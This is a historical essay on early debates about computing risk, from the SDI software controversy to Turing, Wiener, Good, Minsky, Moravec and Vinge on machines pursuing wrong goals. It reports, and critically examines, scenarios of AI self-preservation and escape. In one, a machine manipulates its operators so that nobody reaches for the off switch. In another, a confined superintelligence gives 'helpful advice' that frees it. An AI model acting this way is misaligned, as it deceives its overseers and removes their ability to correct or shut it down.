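In 1985 the SDI office set up a panel to advise it on the computing needed to manage a battle in space. One member, David Parnas of the University of Victoria in Canada, resigned that June. He did not share all of CPSR's objections to military computing, which made his criticism more awkward for the SDI office. His resignation letter, quoted by Finn and DuPont, described "the dollar figures dazzling everyone" at the first meetings, and speakers who were delighted to have an unreachable goal because it would give them technical problems to work on for ever.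 He attached eight short papers explaining why nobody would be able to trust the software.

Parnas began with a difference between programs and most other engineered things. If a bridge holds up under 10 tonnes and under 20, an engineer can be fairly sure that it will hold up under 15, because a small change in the load has a small effect. Software gives no such assurance. Changing a single digit can send a program down a completely different path, so success in two cases says little about a third that lies between them. Suppose that a program's behaviour depends on 60 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a particular sensor is working. (The number is invented, and far too low for SDI.) A computer that ran a million tests a second would need

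2⁶⁰ ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 1,150,000,000,000 seconds,

or about 36,500 years, to try every combination. Programmers can do better than this when they know that some conditions do not affect each other, but then they are relying on their understanding of the program and no longer on the tests.

A missile shield would add difficulties of its own. Its designers could not know in advance what the enemy's warheads and decoys would look like. An attack would destroy some of the computers while the rest had to keep working together. As with NORAD's warning system, nobody could test the shield under real conditions, and the battle would be over before anyone could correct a mistake.

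Some people in the SDI office expected AI to solve the software problem too. Major Simon Worden said "a human programmer can't do this", so the office would develop AI systems to write the software and others to find the errors. Parnas dismissed the idea. A program that writes programs still needs somebody to tell it exactly what the result should do, and he thought rules copied from human experts were usually incomplete and often inconsistent.

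### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy objected to the critics on a Stanford electronic bulletin board in August 1985, and Neumann reprinted the messages in his newsletter on computer risks. McCarthy complained that newspapers were treating the critics as spokesmen for computer science, and that one critic had said the programs were impossible "for fundamental computer science reasons". He knew of no accepted principle that could show that a mathematically possible program could not be written and debugged, though he admitted that he did not know the software engineering literature. He took no position on whether SDI was feasible, but he hoped it was.

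Parnas answered that McCarthy was criticising a paper he had not read. Parnas had claimed that nobody could know with confidence that the program met its specification, or that the specification was the right one. This was weaker and, he said, safer than claiming that the program could be shown to be impossible to write, which he had never done.

The two men disagreed about verification, not about whether the software could exist. A team might write a perfect program for SDI by luck or brilliance, and Parnas's argument would still hold, because nobody could tell it from one with a fatal mistake. McCarthy thought researchers might develop new methods that combined simulation with mathematical proof. Parnas had already given his reason for doubting this, which was that a proof needs a correct specification to start from. A simulation has the same limit, because it contains only the attacks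 its programmers have thought of. In his next message, which he may have written before Parnas's letter reached him, McCarthy did not address specifications. He wondered instead whether the critics simply opposed American defence policy and had gone looking for arguments.

His better argument was that he did not see how anyone could yet judge how difficult the programs would be, because the government had not even settled which physical principles the weapons would use. Parnas thought he already knew enough to judge, because any shield would face unknown targets and go untested until it was needed. Whether one accepts Parnas's conclusion depends largely on whether those general facts are enough to judge a system that nobody has designed.

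Two other readers tried to separate the question of whether the task was mathematically impossible from whether it was practical. Gary Martins, who ran a software company, agreed with McCarthy that no one could prove it mathematically impossible, but called that part of his argument rather trivial. McCarthy had also denied that computer science could show the task to be impractical, and Martins said that only evidence could settle that question. Peter Karp of Stanford thought the public needed less than a proof. Because an error in the software might leave cities open to attack, he thought it reasonable to ask people who had spent years debugging large programs how likely this one was to be good enough.

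McCarthy had a wider disagreement with the group that was circulating Parnas's papers. *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility* (1984), a note in his computer files, says that the profession's responsibilities include finding ways for computers to improve society. He also complained that Neumann's newsletter reported the dangers of using computers but ignored the dangers of doing without them. Neumann accepted the criticism and began the issue with the case of three fishermen who drowned in a storm that the weather service failed to forecast because nobody had repaired a buoy.

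### What the panel believed

Jim Horning, a software researcher, spent a day with the panel that August, two months after Parnas left it, and wrote a long report for the same newsletter. He had read Parnas's criticisms but not the other side's case, because he was told when he was invited that nobody had written it yet. The members agreed with Parnas that existing methods could not produce the software for the system the Pentagon had first described, and that AI and mathematical proof would not solve the problem.

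The panel hoped to make the problem easier by designing the software first. Each satellite might then have its own simple program and fight more or less alone, so that a failure in one would not spread to the others. The panel was also willing to lower the standard, and some members suggested that the system need not work at all as long as the Soviet Union feared that it might. Another idea was to put the computers into orbit five or ten years before the weapons and watch for errors, but someone objected that this would leave out the situations that mattered.

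Horning was struck by their faith in money. Launching the satellites alone might cost $500 billion, and the members found it hard to believe that any technical problem could survive a budget of that size. He told them that progress in software depended on a small number of first-rate people, and that a flood of money would turn those people into administrators. He also warned them that programs develop new kinds of problem each time they become ten times larger, so success with a million lines of code would not guarantee success with ten million. One military laboratory had put the requirement at 24.61 million lines, in work that panel members mentioned with contempt. (The critics in the Los Angeles Times story who spoke of 10 million "computer programs" probably meant lines.)

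Richard Lipton, a member of the panel, asked how anyone could call its proposal impossible when the panel did not yet know what it would propose. He contrasted computer scientists with physicists, who would promise to make a laser a billion times stronger if someone offered them enough money. Horning came away respecting the members but unwilling to take responsibility for the software himself. He expected the designers to sacrifice reliability, because unreliability is hard to see until the system is in use.

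The panel reported at the end of 1985 that the software was feasible if the Pentagon chose a loosely connected design. Parnas was not persuaded, because satellites that had to share information about thousands of targets would not be independent. He also rejected the view that a shield that might not work was better than none. Reagan had promised to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", but Parnas argued that the United States would keep its missiles because it could not trust the shield, and the Soviet Union would build more in case the shield worked.

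### How the programmes ended

Strategic Computing cost about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 and produced none of the three machines as DARPA had described them. The land vehicle followed a test road in Colorado at about 3 kilometres an hour in 1985 and about 20 in 1987, and DARPA dropped it before the end of the decade. Contractors showed the pilot's associate in simulators, but no fighter went into service with it. The Navy got some useful planning aids. DART was perhaps the best-known success of DARPA's military AI. It helped staff schedule the movement of troops and supplies for the 1991 Gulf War, and they had time to check its answers.

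Nobody formally declared the programme a failure, but DARPA's managers moved its money and people into a new effort to build faster computers. Roland and Shiman called their chapter on this "The Disappearance of Strategic Computing". DARPA had commissioned their history but withdrew its support after a new manager decided that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use an unfavourable one against it. Roland found that veterans of the programme disagreed about its purpose, although most believed it had made a historic contribution to computing. Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, is more doubtful that such gains are worth their cost.

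SDI had cost about $30 billion by 1993. Two of its former directors defended the spending that year in an article reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2023). The Clinton administration also renamed the organisation running SDI that year and gave up the plan for a shield in space. Engineers had developed better sensors and interceptors, but no one ever wrote the software that Parnas and McCarthy had argued about.

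CPSR grew to 3,100 members at the end of the 1980s and then shrank as the Cold War ended. In 1990 it accepted $275,000 from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a new group that campaigned for civil liberties online, and its newsletter turned to privacy and free speech. In 1991 Jeff Johnson, a board member, complained that colleagues wrongly assumed world events had made the military's reliance on computers no longer an issue.

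## Who before 2000 placed the danger in the goals given to a machine?

A few scientists worried that a program might succeed at something its makers did not want, whereas the critics of Strategic Computing and the missile shield mostly feared programs that would fail. The earliest of these scientists were writing around 1950, when the world had only a handful of electronic computers.

### Turing expects machines to take control

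Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory behind general-purpose computers, gave two radio talks on machine intelligence in 1951. The BBC broadcast one, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, on 15 May and repeated it on 3 July. Turing said that if a machine could think, it might think better than people did. He thought people should feel greatly humbled as a species even if they kept it under control, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments.

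Turing went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), which he gave on The '51 Society, a discussion programme from the BBC's Manchester studio. He argued that a machine could learn from experience, much as a child does, and suggested giving its teacher two keys to press, one for pleasure and one for pain. He also argued that such machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", because they need not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", and referred his listeners to Butler's *Erewhon*.

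The conclusion needs a third premise, about what the machines would try to do. Greater intelligence does not lead to control by itself, since a clever adviser can take orders from a duller employer. Turing also didn't describe any harm that would follow. The two keys might have led him to one, because a machine that learns this way will do whatever gets the pleasure key pressed, which may not be what the teacher intended. He doesn't seem to have pursued the thought.

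### Wiener and the wish that comes true

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), lectured to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago on 27 December 1959. The association's journal printed a version the following May. In that article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what somebody has put into it. People who believed this tended to assume that they could step in at any time and change what the machine was doing.

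His counter-example was IBM's program for playing draughts (checkers). A simple draughts program scores each possible move on factors such as the pieces gained or lost and how freely the remaining pieces can move, and the weight it gives each factor never changes. IBM's program also learned, by stopping play from time to time to work out from the record of past games which weights went best with winning. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the man who had programmed it.

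Wiener's argument about danger has four steps:

1. A machine can work faster than people can follow, even if it is no more intelligent than they are.
2. People can correct a machine only if they find out what is going wrong while there is still time to act.
3. The machine pursues the purpose its makers put into it, which may be an incomplete version of what they want.
4. So if a machine acts too fast for anyone to intervene and nobody can undo the results, its makers must get the purpose right before they start it.

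To explain the second step, Wiener used the example of a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have perfectly good muscles but cannot stand up because he can no longer sense where his limbs are. An operator with a working off switch is in the same position if he doesn't know that he should use it. Wiener's everyday example was a factory owner who programs his bottle factory for maximum production. The owner may go bankrupt making bottles nobody will buy before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

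The third step came from folklore. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a magic paw for £200. His son's employers then give him the money as consolation after factory machinery kills the son. Wiener thought that magic in such tales was dangerous because it was literal-minded, and that machines were literal-minded in the same way. He advised people who could not interrupt a machine to make sure beforehand that its purpose was what they really wanted, not just "a colorful imitation of it".

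Wiener also expected learning machines to take over pushing the button in a nuclear war. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country to win on points. The film *WarGames* used nearly the same idea 23 years later, though in the film the war is averted.

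Wiener's argument is unusually modest because it does not rely on a superintelligence. He thought the brain would remain better than any machine at some level for a long time. The argument applies only where events move too fast to stop or do irreparable damage, and neither is true in most factories. He also had no method for getting a machine's purpose right, beyond urging people to use their imagination.

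The same article contains a second argument, which fits badly with the first. Wiener compared machines to slaves, whose owner wants them to be both intelligent and obedient, and wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He imagined clever Greek slaves running the lives of their duller Roman masters, and took this as a reason to expect that machines would become dominant, as Butler had foreseen. The machine in this argument does not really obey, whereas the one in the first does harm by obeying too exactly. A critic could refute the second argument and appear to have refuted both.

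Wiener had been making the first argument for at least ten years. In 1949 the *New York Times* asked him for an essay on the coming machine age, and he wrote that machines would do what people asked, "not what we ought to ask them to do", according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*. The editor turned down two drafts, and the newspaper never ran the piece. *Norbert Wiener* (dusan, 2013) recounts that it lay in MIT's archives until an independent scholar came across it in December 2012.

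### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the draughts program that Wiener used as his example, published a refutation in *Science* in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces its central passage. Samuel argued that a machine only follows instructions, so any intentions it appears to have are the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer wrote. He concluded that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He said that anyone who thought otherwise must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

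Samuel's claim is true in one sense and false in another. Someone who builds the rules of multiplication into a calculator has, in a way, put in the product of every pair of numbers, but does not know most of those products until the calculator displays them. Similarly, Samuel put a method of learning into his draughts program, and the program used it to find ways of playing that he could not have given it himself. Wiener's first two steps depend only on the second sense, in which the results surprise the builder.

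Samuel's refutation works against the comparison with slaves. A draughts program has no interests that could conflict with its owner's, and Samuel was right that a faster one would not acquire them. But the refutation does not answer the warning about the monkey's paw. If a machine's output depends entirely on what people put into it, then a mistake in the purpose they give it will affect the output too, which was Wiener's point. Samuel even allowed for instrumental goals. A programmer who tells a machine to win a war game has not told it to sacrifice cities, but sacrificing them could be a "subsidiary intention" that follows from the order to win.

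Samuel did not change his mind. The abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describes the subject as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In 1981 the mathematician Masani, who was collecting Wiener's papers, asked Samuel to comment on some of them. Samuel (1981) wrote in his drafts that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with automation and had died too soon to see that his fears were largely unjustified. He preferred Wiener's 1952 conclusion that the machine's dangers were only those of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", which he called still valid. Yet a nuclear command machine with badly chosen rules for victory would be such an embodiment. The two men's views were closer than Samuel realised, and differed mainly over how much damage human stupidity could do through a fast machine.

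### Good and the intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, added the idea of machines that design other machines. He first presented it to researchers at an IBM laboratory in New York State in December 1958. The printed lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), is mostly about whether engineers should copy the brain. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had designed the perceptron, an early learning network.

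In that lecture, Good said that an organisation with an aim and a procedure for reaching it is learning if it changes the procedure in the light of experience and tends to improve it. Learning in this sense doesn't change the aim, so a machine with a bad aim would only get better at reaching it.

Later in the lecture, in a passage that people now quote, Good argued that a sufficiently good machine could design an even better one. This would lead to an "explosion", after which people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. The result might be a Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. He concluded that "the important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings." Turing's argument had lacked a premise about what the machines would try to do, and Good supplied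 one by making the outcome depend on their aim. He did not discuss what serving people would involve, though Williamson had already shown readers of *Astounding*, through humanoids with exactly that aim, how badly it could turn out.

Good put the argument more carefully in talks in 1962 and 1963, which became his best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He defined an *ultraintelligent machine* as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good called this an *intelligence explosion*. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us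 how to keep it under control".

He thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but this depends on how quickly the work gets harder. Suppose that the first machine needs two years to design its successor and that each successor needs half as long as the one before. (These figures are invented.) The total time for any number of generations is then less than

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

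But if the easy improvements come first and each new design takes 50% longer than the last, the gaps between generations are 2 years, 3 years, 4½ years and so on. Progress then slows down even though every machine is better than the one that made it. Good's definition guarantees that the machines could improve on themselves, but not that they would do so faster and faster.

Good answered two other objections. The physicist B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because people could already make human brains by having children. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. A science fiction story had suggested that a machine might refuse to design a better one for fear of losing its job. Good thought the machine could avoid being replaced by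 gradually improving itself with new equipment.

Despite his warnings, Good favoured building the machine. He opens his paper by declaring that human survival depends on doing so early. He took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or one "megakeynes". He doubted that anyone would invest more than a thousandth of a Keynes, or £100 million, in building it. On those figures, the investment would pay if its chance of success were better than one in a billion.

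That calculation assumes that the machine would be a benefit, and Good admitted that "the sign is uncertain", since the human race might instead become redundant. The uncertainty makes a great difference. Suppose that a project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the machine, which then has a 40 per cent chance of being worth one megakeynes and a 60 per cent chance of doing the same amount of damage. (These figures are invented too.) The project's expected value is

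0.001 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.0002 megakeynes,

or a loss of 200 Keyneses. It would be a terrible bargain even if it cost nothing. So the case for building the machine depends on the chance that it turns out well, and Good's paper has very little about how to improve that chance.

He did guess correctly how such machines might learn. He expected the first one to contain a vast artificial neural network and to learn from "positive and negative reinforcement", with an instructor who would treat it much like a child. An engineer could not write the aim of serving human beings directly into such a machine, so it would have to learn that aim from its lessons.

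### Why not switch it off?

By 1970 Good was less relaxed about control. Some people had suggested keeping a hand on the power switch, as Turing had on the radio. In a paper from that year, quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Good described how a machine might get round this safeguard. It could recommend its own operators, advise paying them well, and choose older men, who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have opponents of machinery ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and eventually imprisoned or executed.

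People in this scenario carry out the machine's recommendations because each one looks reasonable and they have come to rely on its advice, so the machine doesn't need weapons or secrecy, at least at first. Colossus kept power by killing people, whereas Good's machine starts with recommendations on personnel policy. Good concluded that people had to watch the machines' "motivation", as they do with politicians. This went beyond Wiener, whose operators fail to use the switch in time because events move too fast. Good's operators have plenty of time, but the machine uses that time to make sure they never want to reach for the switch.

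Good did not explain why the machine would mind being switched off. Staying on might help it do its job, which would make survival an instrumental goal, or the machine might simply be ambitious. His story fits either explanation equally well, and his comparison with politicians suggests he may not have distinguished between them.

Governments might also give up control without any such scheming. The same timeline quotes a writer named Cade, who argued in 1966 that a nation with a superhuman machine would want its advice on national policy. The advice would be worse if the nation held back information, but sharing everything would virtually surrender the country to the machine's judgement. Any nation that hesitated would risk being dominated by one that had not. In Cade's argument, the machine's goals can be good, and the harm comes from nations handing over decisions because they are competing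 with each other.

Good proposed an association to study all this and hoped that by 1980 people would have discussed the implications and safeguards thoroughly. Computer scientists did start an organisation soon after 1980, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, but it took up unreliable military software instead. Good could be strangely calm about failure. He wrote that if machines replaced people and were not conscious, the result would be a "zombie world" with a value of zero, which he thought preferable to societies where most people live in misery.

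In 1982 Good returned to the question of what goal to give the machine. An ethical machine seemed to need an account of ethics, and philosophers had failed to agree on one in 2,500 years. Good suggested that people might build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems. This has the same weakness as his hope in 1965 that the machine would explain how to control it. People could rely on its answer only if it already had the goal of giving an honest and useful one, and giving it the right goal was the original problem.

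### Minsky on wishes nobody understands

Marvin Minsky of MIT, one of the founders of AI, wrote about the same danger in an afterword to the 1984 edition of Vernor Vinge's short science fiction novel *True Names* (1981). In the novel, hackers who meet in an imaginary world inside a computer network come up against a program that has been quietly gathering power. Most of the afterword is about how the mind works, but a few paragraphs deal with the future of programming.

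Minsky expected that programmers would eventually stop writing out every step and instead describe what they wanted, leaving a very capable program to work out how to do it. He argued that the more freedom a servant has to choose the means, the more ways he has of getting the task wrong and the less likely his master is to foresee what will happen. By the time the master discovers that the servant has misunderstood him, it may be too late to turn back. So people take a risk whenever they give up responsibility for understanding how their wishes will be carried out. Minsky's illustrations included the sorcerer's apprentice and "The Monkey's Paw", both of which Wiener had used.

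Minsky also saw a difficulty that Wiener had missed. Wiener treated a wrong purpose as a failure of communication, in which people know what they want but fail to convey it. Minsky thought that people often deceive themselves when they believe they have a clear wish they can't quite express, because human goals are themselves ambiguous. If he was right, a better language for giving orders would not be enough. Borning had pointed out that no formal method can check whether a specification matches what people want, and on Minsky's account people may have no settled goals to check it against.

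Minsky thought the greatest risk would come from programs designed to make themselves more powerful. Such programs would tempt people by saving them the effort of working out what to wish for. A slightly careless design could then put the machine's goals ahead of its owners'. He mentioned *With Folded Hands*, *Colossus* and HAL as examples of how this might happen. He offered no remedy. The afterword appeared in the same year as *The Terminator*, which reached far more people.

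### Weld and Etzioni write the rule down

Ten years later, Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, tried to address the problem. They were building "softbots", programs that ran errands for their users on computer networks. In *The First Law of Robotics (A Call to Arms)* (1994), they asked how to give such a program a version of Asimov's rule against harming people.

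Their softbots relied on a *planner*, a program that takes a description of how things are, a list of possible actions with their effects, and a goal, and searches for a series of actions that will reach the goal. Any series that reaches it counts as a success, whatever its other effects.

Suppose a disk is 95 per cent full and someone tells the planner to bring it below 90 per cent. The disk holds a student's thesis, which has no backup, and a set of photographs, which has a copy on tape. Each takes up 6 per cent of the disk, so deleting either one would bring it down to 89 per cent. The planner has no reason to prefer deleting the photographs, so it may well delete the thesis.

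Weld and Etzioni's first constraint, *dont-disturb*, names a condition that the program must not make false. Here the condition could be

every file is still on the disk, or has a copy on tape.

Deleting the thesis would make this condition false, so the planner has to reject any plan that does so. Deleting the photographs would leave the condition true because of the tape. If there were no photographs, the planner could copy the thesis to tape and then delete it, since the condition would hold at every stage. If there were no tape either, the planner would have to refuse the request.

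The second constraint, *restore*, is weaker. It lets the program change something temporarily as long as it tries to put it back. If the program has to unlock a folder to get at the photographs, for example, it should lock the folder again afterwards. Avoiding harm takes priority over the user's goal, so the program may refuse an order. Restoring things ranks below the goal, so the program won't abandon a task just because it would leave a mess.

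Dont-disturb covers only changes that the program itself makes, so the program need not stop the student if she decides to delete the thesis. Weld and Etzioni left out the half of Asimov's First Law that deals with inaction. This kept their softbot from controlling people in order to protect them, as Williamson's humanoids do, but it also meant the softbot could let a disaster happen without breaking any rule.

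The method checks plans reliably, but only against conditions that someone has thought to write down. The condition above protects files but not privacy, so a softbot could have obeyed it while copying the thesis to a tape that anyone could read. Weld and Etzioni also assumed that the program had complete and correct knowledge of its surroundings and of what its actions would do, which is reasonable for a tidy disk but much less so for a battlefield. A strict prohibition also rules out plans that would do a small harm for a large benefit.

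They knew that they had solved only a little of the problem, and they used the subtitle to ask colleagues to join in. But they had turned a worry from folklore and fiction into something a computer could check. This made it easier to see that getting a program to respect a list of conditions was ordinary engineering, and that the hard part was writing the whole list, which nobody knew how to do.

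### Who heard them

Wiener reached the public for a few years. On 11 January 1960, two weeks after he gave his lecture, *Time* covered it under the headline "Revolt of the Machines", according to *Norbert Wiener*, a collection of his sayings. Freethink reproduces another newspaper headline, "Machines That Think Held Evil", and one reporting the opposite view, "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World". The talk of revolt and evil had little to do with the monkey's paw and matched the weaker of Wiener's two arguments, which was also the one that Samuel could answer.

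Magazines continued to mix different fears about machines. In 1961 *Life* ran a long feature called "The Machines Are Taking Over", and Rough Type's *The machines are taking over* describes a list of factory and professional jobs that computers were taking. In *Fortune*, Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) mentioned the sorcerer's apprentice and Frankenstein's monster in the same sentence. Both were examples of an old fear that inventions might destroy people, although the apprentice's broom carries out its order too well and the monster turns on its maker.

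Wiener was still trying to correct this impression in the last weeks of his life. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, published in U.S. News & World Report on 24 February 1964, an interviewer asked him whether computers might get the upper hand. He said that there was definitely a danger, and that it was "essentially intellectual laziness", since people were too dazzled by the word "machine" to ask what they should leave to one. He died on 18 March. His book *God and Golem, Inc.*, which took up the same themes, won a National Book Award in 1965. Hong's *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (2004) begins with the interview.

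The other authors had far smaller audiences. Turing's talk was broadcast on the radio programme The '51 Society, but the text wasn't printed until 1996, in a philosophy journal. Good's 1959 lecture was an IBM research report, and his 1965 paper appeared in a yearly volume for computer specialists. Good had at least one attentive reader, the engineer Julius Lukasiewicz, who wrote in 1974 that the survival of man "may depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". This repeats the opening of Good's paper almost word for word, but Lukasiewicz then warned that the machine might take over instead. Weld and Etzioni wrote for an AI conference, and few people seem to have answered their call to arms in the 1990s.

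Where they published is probably only part of the reason, since physicists' warnings about nuclear winter also began in journals and became famous. Good was writing about a machine that did not exist, and the expert systems of the 1980s, with their hand-written rules, gave people little reason to expect it soon. Newspapers could report a false missile alarm with a date and a number of bombers, but no badly chosen goal had caused a comparable event. The idea is also hard to put in a headline because nobody in it intends harm.

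Good and Minsky came close to reaching a mass audience once, when both advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*. HAL kills the crew to protect its mission, which is much closer to their argument than anything in *The Terminator*. But viewers have to work out HAL's motives for themselves, and they can easily conclude that the computer has simply gone mad.

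## What did researchers and futurists tell the public about being replaced by machines?

From the late 1970s, some of the people who built computers and robots wrote in earnest, in books and magazine articles, about machines that would take humanity's place. One of them looked forward to it. Samuel Butler had described the same prospect in 1863, though possibly as a joke.

Hans Moravec spent most of the 1970s working on Stanford University's slow robot cart. By 1979 it could cross a room three times out of four, he said in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile in *Wired* magazine. Moravec attributed much of the cart's limitations to slow computers. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an article for the science fiction magazine *Analog*, he wrote that computers were still 100,000 to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at tasks such as seeing. This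 diagnosis was hopeful because computers were getting faster every year.

### Drexler and machines that copy themselves

K. Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced many readers to nanotechnology, the idea of building things atom by atom. Drexler imagined molecule-sized machines called assemblers that could make almost any product cheaply, including more assemblers. He also warned, in a passage reproduced in the technical book *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, that tough artificial bacteria could crowd out real ones and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People later called this the "gray goo" problem.

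The danger comes from doubling. Suppose that a machine can copy itself in an hour and that every copy does the same. (The hour is invented.) After 36 hours there would be

2³⁶ ≈ 69,000,000,000 machines.

The growth would stop when the machines ran out of energy or raw material, but machines that could digest living things could use plants and people as raw material. These machines would displace humanity without any intelligence.

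Drexler also expected machines more intelligent than people, and he thought they would give power to whoever owned them. Rulers have always needed subjects to grow food, pay taxes and fight. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) paraphrased Drexler's worry that governments with such technology might "simply decide that they no longer need citizens". In this scenario, the harm comes from people giving orders that the machines obey.

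Drexler feared extinction but thought people could prevent it. According to a futurist's review of his book *Engines of Creation* from Foresight International, he argued that competition made it impossible to slow technology down, so society had to get better at foreseeing its dangers. He founded the Foresight Institute to help society do this. He suggested controlling machines more intelligent than people through built-in rules or physical confinement, so that people could examine the machines' work before using it.

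### Moravec's artificial children

Moravec was running a robot laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University when he set out his views at length in *Mind Children* (1988). The book later appeared in six other languages. John McCarthy had advised Harvard University Press to publish it. He wrote in his report, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), that he found some of the ideas convincing and others not, and that he expected most readers to feel the same.

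Moravec predicted a world in which humanity had been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". People inherit their bodies through genes, but they also pass on a growing store of knowledge through speech, books and computers. Moravec called this knowledge culture, and he thought it still needed people only because machines could not yet maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. Once they could, our DNA would be "out of a job" and culture would continue without us.

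He told Platt that robots would clean bathrooms and repair cars around 2010. A decade later they would learn from reward and punishment signals, and by 2030 they would plan ahead. By about 2040 they would do every job at least as well as people. Companies would then run without human staff, and governments would tax the companies to give everyone a pension from birth.

Platt asked what would stop such companies from cheating on their taxes. Moravec answered that people would program them to obey the law and that law-abiding companies would suppress any rogues. Platt pointed out that this was a second set of rules for robots that had broken the first. Moravec agreed that the arrangement was unstable and said everything would depend on how well people designed it.

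Moravec expected human control of the machines to fail in the end, in space. Companies would move factories and research there to escape regulation, and sooner or later one would go bankrupt and leave its machines unsupervised. The machines would keep competing for matter and sunlight, improve rapidly, and eventually try to take over the Earth as well. He thought the takeover would be "swift and painless", and gave his whole forecast at least a 50 per cent chance of coming true.

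In this story, nobody intends the outcome and nothing malfunctions. The machines displace people because their makers gave them a drive to compete, which outlasted the companies it was meant to serve, so the story also involves a wrong goal. Moravec welcomed the result. He regarded the robots as our children and thought their taking over was no more tragic than one human generation following another. His earlier paper, *The Universal Robot*, described robots as "perfect slaves" that would become indispensable and slowly develop purposes of their own.

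### Must a culture build its successors to survive?

Moravec expected readers to ask why anyone should hurry towards being replaced by machines. In a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, he answered that "we have very little choice, if our culture is to remain viable". He argued that sooner or later a deadly virus will evolve, an asteroid will strike or the sun will expand, and that a larger and more capable culture is better at detecting and dealing with such dangers. Intelligent machines would make a culture more capable, so he concluded that a culture must build them to survive.

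The argument may show that people should build such machines eventually, but it doesn't show that they should hurry. The sun will not expand for billions of years. Suppose that natural disasters have a one in a million chance of ending humanity in any year, and that rushing to build the machines carries a 10 per cent chance of a takeover that people would regret. Suppose also that a century of extra care would cut that chance to 9 per cent. (All three figures are invented.) The century's delay adds a risk of about

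100 × 0.000001 = 0.0001,

or 0.01 per cent, and removes a risk of 1 per cent, which is 100 times as large. The first figure could be somewhat higher, but people have survived natural disasters for a few hundred thousand years, so it cannot be very much higher.

Dangers that people create, such as nuclear war or an engineered virus, may be far more likely than an asteroid strike, and they give Moravec a better reason to hurry. But stopping these dangers may not require a machine that can replace us. A telescope and a rocket might deal with an asteroid, and after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, NORAD needed better procedures.

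A deeper problem is that Moravec's argument gives a good reason only to someone who already thinks of the robots as descendants. An asteroid and a robot takeover would both end the human species, but he preferred the takeover because he thought culture would survive it. He supported the comparison by saying that the robots would start from our programming and keep many of our values. But his own account of what happens in space makes it unlikely that they would keep them. Machines competing for all available matter would tend to lose any value that slowed them down, including kindness to people, which would mean leaving raw material on Earth unused.

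Moravec also argued that competition leaves people no choice, because machines only as clever as people would have enormous advantages over them. He compared people like himself to "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". Competition explains why companies and governments might build the machines even if everyone would be better off without them, but it is not a reason to welcome them.

### Why Vinge thought confinement would fail

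Vernor Vinge wrote the novel *True Names* and taught mathematical sciences at San Diego State University. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) recalled that he first presented his forecast to the public in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. Ten years later he developed it in a paper for a NASA symposium, and *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly different version for general readers.

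Vinge took up Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and concluded that nobody could predict what would follow it, so he called the event the Singularity. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought Good had missed the most disturbing consequence, that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits".

He then attacked both of Drexler's safeguards. To show why physical confinement would fail, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. The prisoner can speak to the masters and give them advice. A master who takes one minute to consider a suggestion gives the prisoner

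1,000,000 ÷ (60 × 24 × 365) ≈ 1.9 years

to plan the next one. Vinge had little doubt that over a period of years the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would also happen to set him free.

The masters could ignore everything Vinge's prisoner says, but then they would have no reason to keep him. If they act on his advice, they can confine him only as long as they can spot his tricks, and Vinge was right that this is a weakness in any such scheme. His example assumes that the prisoner wants to leave, which is natural for a person but needs an explanation in a machine. Speed also has limits. Vinge himself observed that a dog's mind running very fast for a thousand years of dog time might never reach a single human insight. Similarly, a fast prisoner who knows little about his masters may not learn enough to deceive them.

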